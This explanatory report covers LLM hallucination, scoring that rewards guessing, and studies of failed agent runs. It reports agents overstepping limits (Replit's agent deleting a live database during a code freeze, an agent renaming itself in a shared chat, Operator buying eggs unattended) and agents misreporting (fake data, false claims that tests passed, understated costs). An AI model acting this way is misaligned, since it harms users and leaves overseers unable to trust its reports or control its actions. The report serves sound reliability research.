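Search lowered the average hallucination rate of both GPT-5.2 and Claude. The claim that it makes some models hallucinate more is based on two of the eight comparisons, GPT-5.2 on law and Claude on programming, and both increases could easily be chance. The increases are 2.1 and 3.3 percentage points, while the standard errors of the differences are roughly 1.7 and 2.6 points, given about 1,500 legal claims and 600 programming answers per model. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes both models as hallucinating about 30% of the time with search, which is right for Claude but too low for GPT-5.2.

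Search helped models find real sources much more than it helped them report those sources correctly. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its sources still didn't support 51.6% of its claims. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so they may have filled in details of papers they hadn't read. Claude did better, with 29.5% of its claims unsupported, but it more often cited encyclopaedia-like pages, which are easier to read and summarise.

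Requiring sources therefore helps only if a person or program opens them to check the answer, because the requirement alone doesn't make the answer accurate.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, because its earlier answers had become part of the prompt. In programming, the hallucination rate fell over the conversation instead, as follow-up questions narrowed from building something to fixing one function.

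### Why models learn to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can learn to produce falsehoods even from text that contains none. Their proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every possible statement a probability. Statements above a certain cut-off count as true and the rest as false. If *m* is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly, then in the simplest case:

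$$\text{error rate when writing} \ge 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

|*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| the number of possible errors. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off, which is one divided by |*E*|.

Both kinds of sorting mistake lead to errors in writing. If a false statement gets a probability above the cut-off, the model will sometimes write it. If a true statement falls below the cut-off, the model has given it too little probability, and a calibrated model must have put the missing probability on other unlikely statements. Most of those are false, because false statements far outnumber true ones. For a person's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.003. A well-calibrated model that sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly will get nearly 20% of birthdays wrong when it writes them.

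A model can't work out a stranger's birthday the way it can work out the plural of a noun it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate the size of this problem from facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. The chance that the next birthday to come up is new to the model is then about 20%, by a statistical argument that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that has finished this first stage of training and always answers should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

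Developers then train the model further, and at this stage it could learn to abstain, which means declining to answer when it doesn't know enough. Kalai and colleagues think ordinary grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 10% sure gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduces a test of factual knowledge, makes the same criticism and adds that such tests reinforce overconfidence in later training.

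A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues fits this account. They asked models 350 short questions, some about little-known artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models tended to decline the questions about invented items but guess about the obscure real ones. Their explanation is that a real painting in a local gallery has left some trace in the training text, so a guess about it has some chance of being right, unlike a guess about an invented painting.

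This also means that a test using only invented items would overstate how well models recognise the limits of their knowledge.

### Making a wrong answer cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect this score for answering:

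$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is zero when *p* equals *t*, so answering raises the average score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering. A model that is 60% sure loses an average of 0.6 points, so it should respond "I don't know".

The current version of the AA-Omniscience test already penalises wrong answers and covers the newest models. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answers about 12% of questions wrongly and declines or is partly right on about 9%. It would then be giving wrong answers to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

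That isn't irrational, because with a penalty of 1 point, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would score 79 − 36, or 43. A more cautious model with 60% right and 2% wrong would score 58 with the 1-point penalty, well behind Fable, but 54 with the 3-point penalty. Fable might decline more often if the instructions told it about the larger penalty.

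Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters can't store many facts, so its low rate mostly means that it declines to answer when it lacks the fact.

Whether a refusal is needless depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A trivia app should probably let an unsure model guess, but a pharmacy shouldn't. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions. If it declines them all, it gives up 60 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. If each right answer earns one point, declining loses 20 points when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, and saves 60 when the penalty is three.

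### How far the theory goes

One objection is that the proof applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training, which few people use directly. Kalai and colleagues accept that a finished system need not hallucinate, since a program that answered from a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to everything else never would. Their argument about grading is meant to explain why later training doesn't produce a system closer to this.

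The new scoring rule also assumes that models can estimate how likely they are to be right. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. Under a penalty of 3, it will keep answering and lose 0.6 points per question on average. A penalty during training should push it towards declining the questions it gets wrong, but only if it can learn to tell them from the ones it gets right. The Princeton reliability study found that better-calibrated agents aren't always better at identifying their own mistakes.

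Misread sources are harder for the theory to explain. When a model has a paper's text in its prompt, how often the paper appeared in training no longer matters. Kalai and colleagues reply that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because models are still rewarded for guessing when a search is inconclusive. This may well explain claims about PDFs that a model couldn't open. It seems a weaker explanation for errors about text the model could read, since the model had no need to guess.

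The proposal to change the scoring is also still mostly an argument, because Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new rule and show that it hallucinated less. Developers could already penalise wrong answers in their own training even if the public tests don't change, and some may avoid doing so because users prefer an answer to a refusal. But a developer has less reason to release a cautious model if it drops down the rankings, so the tests probably do matter.

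### When a guess becomes an action

A wrong guess does more harm when an agent acts on it, but the agent, unlike someone taking an exam, can usually check first.

Suppose cancelling the right hotel room is worth 10 euros to a customer and cancelling the wrong one costs 190. If the agent can only cancel or give up, it should cancel when it is more than 95% sure, since 190/(10 + 190) is 0.95. Now suppose it can ask the customer which room they mean, at a cost of 1 euro in lost time. Asking first is then worth 9 euros. If *g* is the gain from the right action, *L* the loss from the wrong one and *c* the cost of checking, the agent should act without checking only if:

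$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{g + L}$$

Here the threshold is 99.5%. Guessing is less reasonable when the agent can easily ask. Asking also avoids a needless refusal, because the customer still gets the room cancelled.

Agents often don't check their assumptions. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, examined the records of 900 runs by Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1 on tasks involving files, spreadsheets and databases. In one recurring failure, the agent replaced a missing item with a plausible alternative instead of reporting that it was missing. In another, it guessed how a database was organised without looking.

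Suppose a manager asks for last year's sales to Northfield Ltd, but the database lists only Northgate Ltd. If the agent queries Northgate instead, every tool call succeeds and the manager gets a real figure for the wrong company. This error is harder to notice than an invented number because the run's log contains a real query that returned the figure.

Roig attributes these substitutions to over-helpfulness, much as Anthropic explained Claudius's bad deals. Another explanation, from the theory of guessing, is that an agent that earns credit only for finished tasks gains nothing by reporting that Northfield isn't there. Larger models did not reliably avoid these errors. The 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick did only slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter Granite on some tasks involving uncertainty. DeepSeek V3.1 was much more dependable, which Roig credits to its later training,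 because the earlier DeepSeek V3 had the same architecture but scored lower.

Roig developed the categories while reading the runs and tested the models without their reasoning modes. The study is therefore better evidence that substitution recurs across models than of how common it is in today's agents.

### Telling models not to guess

A small test from September 2026 shows that newer models also substitute other details for missing ones. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* describes 42 pairs of web pages that differ by one row. One page in each pair contains a requested detail, such as the current price, and the other doesn't. Both contain a decoy, such as "Was $493.00". When the requested detail is missing, the model should leave the field empty.

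The 16 models tested invented values for 70.7% of missing fields when they had no instruction about missing values. When they were told to use "null", a standard marker for an empty field, and not to guess, they did so for 20.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 invented values out of 36 to one, while Solar Pro 4 went from 35 to 19.

This is a large gain from a simple instruction, but the evidence has limits. Earn an Honest Dollar runs a marketplace where agents buy services from one another, and it tested each model once. Part of the improvement may have come from telling the models that an empty field was acceptable, which they might not otherwise have assumed. The rates come only from pages where the detail was missing, so they don't show whether the instruction made models leave out details that were there.

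Reasoning before answering reduces hallucination less dependably. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate barely changed between low and high effort, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its ordinary one. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

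### When the tool is wrong

Looking things up works only if the tool is right. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a tool's report conflicts with what they learned in training. They first asked five small open models 542 questions about facts such as names and dates, and required a best guess. They then asked again with a tool's report in the prompt. Because they wrote the reports themselves, they knew in every case whether the model's first answer and the tool's report were each right.

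The models usually followed the tool's report, even when it was wrong. When their own answer was right and the report was wrong, the four instruction-tuned models kept their answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When their answer was wrong and the report was right, they followed the report in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases, although the best response would have been to point out the conflict and abstain.

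The models did much better when the tool returned an error message, abstaining between 73.9% and 99.5% of the time. The agents in the Princeton study also handled explicit errors well, but nothing marks a wrong date in the usual format as an error.

Varlamov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples of the right choice. The table shows the percentages before and after:

| Model | Kept its right answer against a wrong tool | Followed a right tool | Abstained after a tool error |
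|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 → 31.6 | 93.1 → 92.8 | 84.4 → 70.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 → 26.9 | 86.3 → 91.8 | 99.5 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5 → 3.3 | 91.8 → 97.7 | 80.6 → 77.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9 → 53.4 | 86.0 → 57.9 | 73.9 → 16.2 |

Llama and Gemma got better at resisting wrong reports and remained willing to use correct ones. Mistral improved most at resisting wrong reports (first column), but it became so much less willing to use correct ones that it would be a worse agent in almost any setting. Suppose its memory is right half the time and its tool is right 95% of the time, independently of each other. Out of 1,000 questions, only its memory would be right on 25, and only the tool would be right on 475. Mistral would gain about 11 correct answers in the first group from the training and lose about 133 in the second.

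All four models also became less likely to abstain after a tool error. Abstention after errors or on questions that had no answer fell in 19 of 20 combinations of model and fine-tuning or prompting method. For fine-tuning, a likely cause is that every preferred response in the examples was an answer, never "I don't know", so the models practiced choosing between two answers but never rejecting both.

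These models are small, and larger ones may judge a tool's output more sensibly. Trusting a tool also makes sense when it is usually right, as a hotel's booking system should be. But an agent can tell the user about a disagreement instead of settling it silently. Varlamov and colleagues had two people judge 100 such conflicts. The judges generally preferred the assistant to mention the disagreement, and when neither source was right, they preferred a clear statement of uncertainty to an unexplained refusal.

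## Ninety-five failed runs, read step by step

An agent that accepts a wrong tool report at its third step may base the next fifty steps on it. Researchers have to read trajectories to learn how often this happens and what could have stopped it. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs back to where they began in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The errors usually entered early, and in most runs the agent ignored evidence against them. Because the sample included only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover, but a larger study of coding agents suggests that they often do.

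### How errors compound

In the simplest model of a long task, an agent has to get *N* independent steps right, each with probability *p*. Its chance of success is:

$$P = p^N$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Its chance of success falls below half at 69 steps.

One error seems to make the next more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which models became less accurate after the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. They also cite results showing that edits by SWE-agent, a programming agent running on GPT-4, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that gap may come from hard tasks, which produce more failed edits. Sinha's result doesn't have this problem, because the researchers chose where to put the errors.

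A more general formula lets the risk change from step to step:

$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-\lambda_t)$$

Here *λ_t* is the chance that the run fails at step *t*, given that it hasn't failed already. In the simple model this is always 1%. In a real run it might jump after the agent misreads a web page and fall again once the agent corrects the mistake.

Wang and colleagues use invented numbers to illustrate how much correcting errors can matter. Suppose that at each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never corrects an error, and about 60% survive if it has a 25% chance of correcting the error at each step.

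### Fourteen kinds of failure

The best-known list of ways in which teams of agents fail is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, applied it to more than 1,600 runs by seven systems. They developed the list itself from a close reading of 150 runs. It has 14 types in three groups:

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
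| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking the work | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

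This classification treats disobeying a role as a design failure, although the experiments on echoing suggest that training can cause it too. It lists failing to ask for clarification under misalignment between agents, even when the agent should have asked a human user. It has no separate type for hallucination, so an invented test result might be classified as an incorrect check.

Wang and colleagues report that three annotators reached a high Cohen's kappa of 0.88 on these labels, but on only 15 runs. A model judge then labelled the full collection. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, reports that model judges can disagree about the specific type of failure even when given the same answer and definitions. The proportions of each type in the full collection therefore deserve less trust than the list of types.

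A sample of 150 runs is probably enough to find the broad kinds of failure but not the rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested this by drawing random samples from 3,211 failed runs. Samples of 50 contained every broad category in its scheme but only 81% of its 26 specific labels, and finding 99% of the labels took 2,000 runs. Sycophancy, which lost the vending machine businesses a good deal of money, was among the rarest labels, and MAST has no type for it.

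A failure type can also appear in a run without making it fail. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents investigated faults in computer systems. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs included repeated steps, because an engineer often has to check the same measurement twice to see whether a system is stabilising.

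Sebin and colleagues therefore tried to separate fatal failures from harmless ones, but they treat incorrect checking inconsistently. They call it the strongest predictor of failure, then list it among the problems agents can recover from. They also compared models, and found that failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash showed an average of 2.6 types of failure, compared with 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B.

### Finding the step that mattered

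In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs to identify the step at which each went wrong, which a list of failure types doesn't show. They named the collection Who&When. In each run, a team of agents tried to answer a question from GAIA or AssistantBench, a test of time-consuming web research. The program CaptainAgent assembled a new team for each of 126 runs. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents.

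Three experts marked the decisive error in each run, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the decisive step is:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

Here *τ* is the original run, and *τ^(t)* is the same run with step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The experts worked from the logs, so they had to judge how the corrected run would have gone. They spent about 84 hours on the task, or 27 minutes per run. Before they discussed their labels, each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own.

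Language models did much worse at finding the step. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the decisive step in 14.2%. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) got better results by converting each run into a graph of reasoning and actions and checking it for specific faults. Their method found the step in up to 78% of the CaptainAgent runs but only up to 34% of the longer Magentic-One runs. They also warn that the human labels tend to mark the first apparent mistake, which a capable agent may later repair.

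### Where the errors began

Wang and colleagues took 88 of their 95 runs from Who&When and seven from the MAST collection. In each run, they looked for what they call the origin of the failure, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. They then recorded how the error spread, what contradicted it and how the agents responded.

In 42% of runs, the failure began when an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 26%, it began when an agent fabricated something, such as by falsely claiming to have looked something up. Some agents passed a placeholder like "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, and the tool reported success. In another 11%, an agent misread or dropped something it had observed. The rest began with faulty tools, garbled messages between agents, defective instructions or the environment.

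In the Who&When runs, the median failure originated 18% of the way through the run. Early errors alone don't rule out the simple model, which assumes the same risk of error at every step. With a 10% risk at each of 33 steps, the median first error in a failed run would come about a fifth of the way through, although with a 1% risk at each of 100 steps it would come much later, at step 38. Choosing the earliest fault in each run also lowers the figure.

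Claude did all the annotation, with a separate copy reading each run. Wang and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human annotators on these records, and they expect that a human check might change some of the labels for how errors began. They compared the steps where Claude placed the start of each error with the decisive steps that people had marked in Who&When. The two were within one step of each other in 66% of the CaptainAgent runs and 45% of the Magentic-One runs. The Magentic-One result is more impressive, because the CaptainAgent runs have a median of only nine steps, so a random guess would often land close.

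Claude placed the origin of the failure before the human-labelled step in 37 of the 88 runs. Usually, the agents' plan or list of facts already contained a wrong assumption, and the agents acted on it at the labelled step. Claude placed the origin after the labelled step in 11 runs. In most of these, the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and a different one caused the failure, which is the problem Bi and colleagues warn about.

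### Waiting for Alex Turner

Wang and colleagues explain their method with a run from outside their sample. The run comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, and the agent used Amazon's Nova Pro model. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server.

The agent had administrator rights in the chat. Its second action in the browser opened the page for managing users, and seven actions later it had renamed its own account "Alex Turner". The directory now listed two people with that name. The agent guessed two web addresses and ran two searches, none of which helped. It then opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, greeted him as Alex and asked for the repository's address.

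Whenever the harness prompted it to continue, the agent wrote that it was still waiting for Alex Turner. It did this 81 times, until the run ended after 22 minutes. It never copied the repository, and the account kept its new name.

Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the agent's decision to rename the account instead of searching the directory. That is debatable, because the agent could still have written to the real Alex Turner after the renaming. The message to the wrong person may explain the failure better, but nobody reran the task with either mistake corrected. The renaming also matters because it changed a shared system in a way the user had not requested.

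Three checks could have helped. A rule against editing the user directory would have blocked the renaming, and comparing the name in the message with the recipient's name would have exposed the mix-up. A limit on identical waiting messages would have saved most of the 22 minutes, but the task would still have been unfinished. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have undone the renaming.

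### Evidence that agents ignored

The chat's directory and the message header both showed that something was wrong. Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory likewise contained something that contradicted the error before the failure appeared.

In 41 of those 68 runs, the evidence was in an agent's prompt but the agent never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent assigned to check the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. Some of the evidence probably looks more obvious to a reader who already knows that the run failed.

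Agents, tools or other checks flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. No response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Magentic-One's lead agent keeps a record of progress that can reveal loops. It typically noticed a loop and changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the loop came back in a different form.

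Wang and colleagues included only failed runs, and a run in which agents fully removed the error would probably have succeeded. The absence of any full repair is therefore less worrying than it sounds. Their data are good evidence about how repairs fail but can't show how often repairs succeed.

### One label, several causes

Wang and colleagues also had Claude assign MAST types to each run, and it assigned an average of 2.9 types per run. It assigned "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a garbled message between agents, four with a misread observation and two with defective instructions.

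These causes need different fixes. If an agent invents a fact, the checker needs to ask for its source. But in several CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team the wrong question. A checker on that team could confirm every fact in the answer and still miss the problem unless it compared the question with the user's original request.

Cemri and colleagues give an example of one agent accepting another's false result. The HyperAgent system was fixing a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library. One agent wrote a test that opened an interactive window and required a person to move a slider. The only output was a message about fonts. The agent still reported that the issue "has been resolved", then added, "The above output is just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the results and declared the fix tested.

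This run has two MAST labels, disobeying a role and withholding information. Both describe the agents that reported to the planner, but the planner also ignored the warning in its prompt. The harness could have prevented this by rejecting any claim of testing that came without a record of a completed test.

### Which checks would have helped?

For each run, Wang and colleagues listed the kinds of checks that could have seen the error and acted on it, and picked the most direct one. Several checks could apply to the same run. These had the widest reach:

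| Check | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% | 11 |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% | 20 |

Recording sources was most often the most direct check, mainly because it would have caught fabrications. A harness could reject any fact that has no source.

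Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring an earlier copy of the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and they expect a restored agent to repeat it. They may be too pessimistic about plans, since the Princeton reliability study found that agents often get different results from identical attempts.

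Nobody has tried any of these checks on the 95 tasks, so the percentages are Claude's judgments about what might have worked. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often a judge would stop runs that were going well. A developer would need to know that before adding a judge to a real system, because a judge that objected to every run would catch all 95 failures and still be useless.

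### Answers that no agent wrote

Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw Magentic-One runs end the same way. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the lead agent and returned an error. The lead agent stopped, and the harness's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

A text search of all 184 Who&When runs found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the CaptainAgent runs. This is the most reliable result in the study because the search doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

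In 25 of the 26 runs, the harness printed an answer after the crash. Human annotators blamed the lead agent for four of these failures and another agent, usually the web-browsing agent, for 21. Some of these labels may be right, because the browsing agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash. But a mistake is decisive only if correcting it would have led to success, and in some of these runs the filter might have stopped the team even without the mistake.

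This also affects tests of automatic diagnosis, because a method can score points on these runs by blaming the browsing agent for an answer that came from the harness. MAST has no type for such a crash either. Wang and colleagues recommend counting these runs separately.

### Coding agents that recover

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs by coding agents, both successful and failed. The runs covered seven models and three harnesses on the same 89 command-line tasks. Claude drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and made the final decisions. Their agreement was high, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94, although seeing the same draft may have raised it.

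Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came early here too, at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. In one run, an agent using GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place. It got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to add the files to the project's version history.

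Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of decisive errors to ignoring, misreading or failing to check available information, and 33% to a lack of knowledge or skill. Wang and colleagues similarly found that many errors were wrong decisions made despite adequate information.

Wang and colleagues found that 26% of failures began with a fabrication. Zhao and colleagues also report 26%, but theirs is the share of failures in which the agent invented evidence of success at any point, and 84% of those fabrications began after the run was beyond recovery. The kind of system may partly explain why the studies differ. In the 95-run study, fabrication started 39% of the CaptainAgent failures but only 7% of the Magentic-One failures. The CaptainAgent teams also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the higher rate may not apply to newer agents.

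The successful runs are the clearest evidence against the simple model of compounding errors. In 71% of them, the agent made at least one error and recovered. The overall success rate was 34%, but it would have been about 10% if every error had made the run fail.

An error was visible in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among these runs, the agents responded to at least one sign of an error in 92% of the successful ones but only 37% of the failed ones. This comparison somewhat favors the successful runs, because it counts only responses made before a run was beyond recovery. Failed runs reached that point at around step 12, while successful runs never reached it, so their agents had more time to respond. Still, the gap suggests that agents need to make better use of the evidence they already have, more than they need additional evidence.

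Zhao and colleagues also tested a monitor, a separate model that read each run up to a certain step without being shown how it ended. Given the task's requirements, the monitor caught 28.8% of the runs that were already beyond recovery, compared with 18.2% when given only the task's name. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures while recovery was still possible. The improvement supports giving a checker a clear statement of the task, but these results are far below the 74% reach that Wang and colleagues estimated for a separate judge. Their judge might do better because it would look for ignored evidence instead of predicting failure, but it too would have to work during the run.

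Harness faults are largely missing from this study as well. Of 5,040 possible runs, Zhao and colleagues excluded the 1,197 that crashed or never finished, mainly because of problems with the harness or the computing infrastructure.

### Failures in live systems

Such faults are much more common in developers' own records. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) extracted 1,196 failures from public discussions and code changes on GitHub. They attributed 51.7% to the agent and 47.5% to outside conditions, such as a broken tool or a service that had changed its format. By their count, 63% of the failures belong to types that MAST doesn't cover.

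The same symptom can come from either source. If a tool call fails because the agent invented an argument, the developer needs to change the agent or check its arguments. If the call was valid and the service was down, changing the agent's prompt won't help. GitHub records can't show how common each source is in practice, because developers are more likely to report a broken connection than a poor plan that produced a plausible answer.

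*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes those quieter failures in 22 incidents from a personal assistant that had been running since March 2026. The assistant handles about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest. In every incident, the system was failing for between 13 hours and 60 days while the automated checks showed nothing wrong.

In one incident, an invalid character in text from the web led to a malformed request, and the service returned an error. The program wrote the error message to the same channel as its results, so the message ended up among the notes the model was supposed to analyse. The model wrote a confident report about a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the assistant sent it to the user. The most important repair was to send error messages to a separate channel.

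In another incident, the user received no replies for 13 hours. After finishing a task, the agent had saved its notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a file the harness reserved for a routine check. Text in that file made the model answer every message with a short code, which the harness deleted before delivery.

Wu found that a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, while the system's 4,286 software tests caught almost none. The tests caught so few partly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a failure that a test caught straight away would not have counted as silent. The study also covers only one system, and Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude and without independent annotators. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's messages as a user would, and still finds more silent failures this way than the automated checks do.

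## The deleted Replit database: when an agent does not do what its user meant

In July 2025, a programming agent deleted the live database of an app it was building, although its user had told it to make no more changes. The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. The agent belonged to Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing what they want.

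The deletion was a failure of alignment in the usual sense, a kind of failure that the 2023 list of weaknesses left out. In later experiments, agents often continued with tasks they should have questioned, and some took shortcuts their users had forbidden. People disagree about whether to call such behavior misalignment or ordinary error. The most useful evidence comes from changing what an agent knows and running it again.

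### The code freeze

Lemkin was delighted with Replit at first. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), he built a prototype in a few hours and soon ran up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan. After about a week, he complained that the agent was hiding bugs with fake data and reports, and giving false information about a unit test, which checks one small piece of a program.

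Lemkin also ordered a code freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the order as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and Lemkin's company, SaaStr, counts eleven warnings in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent ran commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It later said that its database queries had come back empty and that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin asked it to rate how severe its actions were, it answered 95 out of 100.

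The agent then confidently told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he could not restore it. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents.

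The agent's fabrication of reports and user data was serious, but in The Register's chronology it came before the deletion, so it can't have been an attempt to hide the deletion. Lemkin complained about the fake data and reports before he found the database gone, and the agent confirmed the deletion when he asked about it. Some reports, including SFist (2025), nevertheless describe the fabrications as a cover-up.

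Nobody outside Replit can say with confidence why the agent broke the freeze. The instruction was only text in a prompt, and nothing in the harness blocked a change to the database. The harness might have dropped the instruction from the prompt after more than 100 hours of work. Or the instruction might still have been there, and the agent might have given more weight to an apparent emergency.

The agent might have mistaken the live database for a test copy. According to SaaStr's account, the development and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. Resetting a database that looks empty is routine during development, but here it would have destroyed real records.

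Lemkin went back to work and tried another freeze on 20 July. The agent broke it at the start of the day's first conversation, seconds after he had posted that such freezes were impossible to enforce. The conversation had just begun, so its length can't explain the violation, but the harness might have started the new session without the earlier instruction.

### What Replit changed

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. He also said Replit would automatically separate development and live databases, make backups easier to restore, give the agent access to its documentation, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

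Separating the databases is the strongest of these changes because it works whether the agent forgets, misreads or disregards an instruction. A Replit spokesperson said that the agent could no longer modify live data "under any circumstance", according to The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025). Replit's 2026 documentation describes an agent that reads live data through a read-only copy.

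With access to documentation, the agent is more likely to answer correctly about backups, but it still has to look up the answer. The planning mode is useful until the user wants the agent to start work again. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is a true freeze, which would let the agent keep working on one part of a program while the rest stayed locked.

Backups also need protection from the agent. In the post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, another founder, lifeof_jer, describes how a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a company's live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting provider. This is one customer's account of a dispute with two suppliers, but it shows why a rollback like Lemkin's can't be the only protection.

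### Eggs for $31.43

Operator, an early web-browsing agent from OpenAI, did less damage with a simpler request. In a column reprinted in the NZ Herald, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes what happened when he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it access to his grocery accounts, which had his credit cards on file.

Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order. It moved to Instacart, a delivery service, and bought a dozen for $13.19 while Fowler was away from his computer. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator then reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page hid some of the fees.

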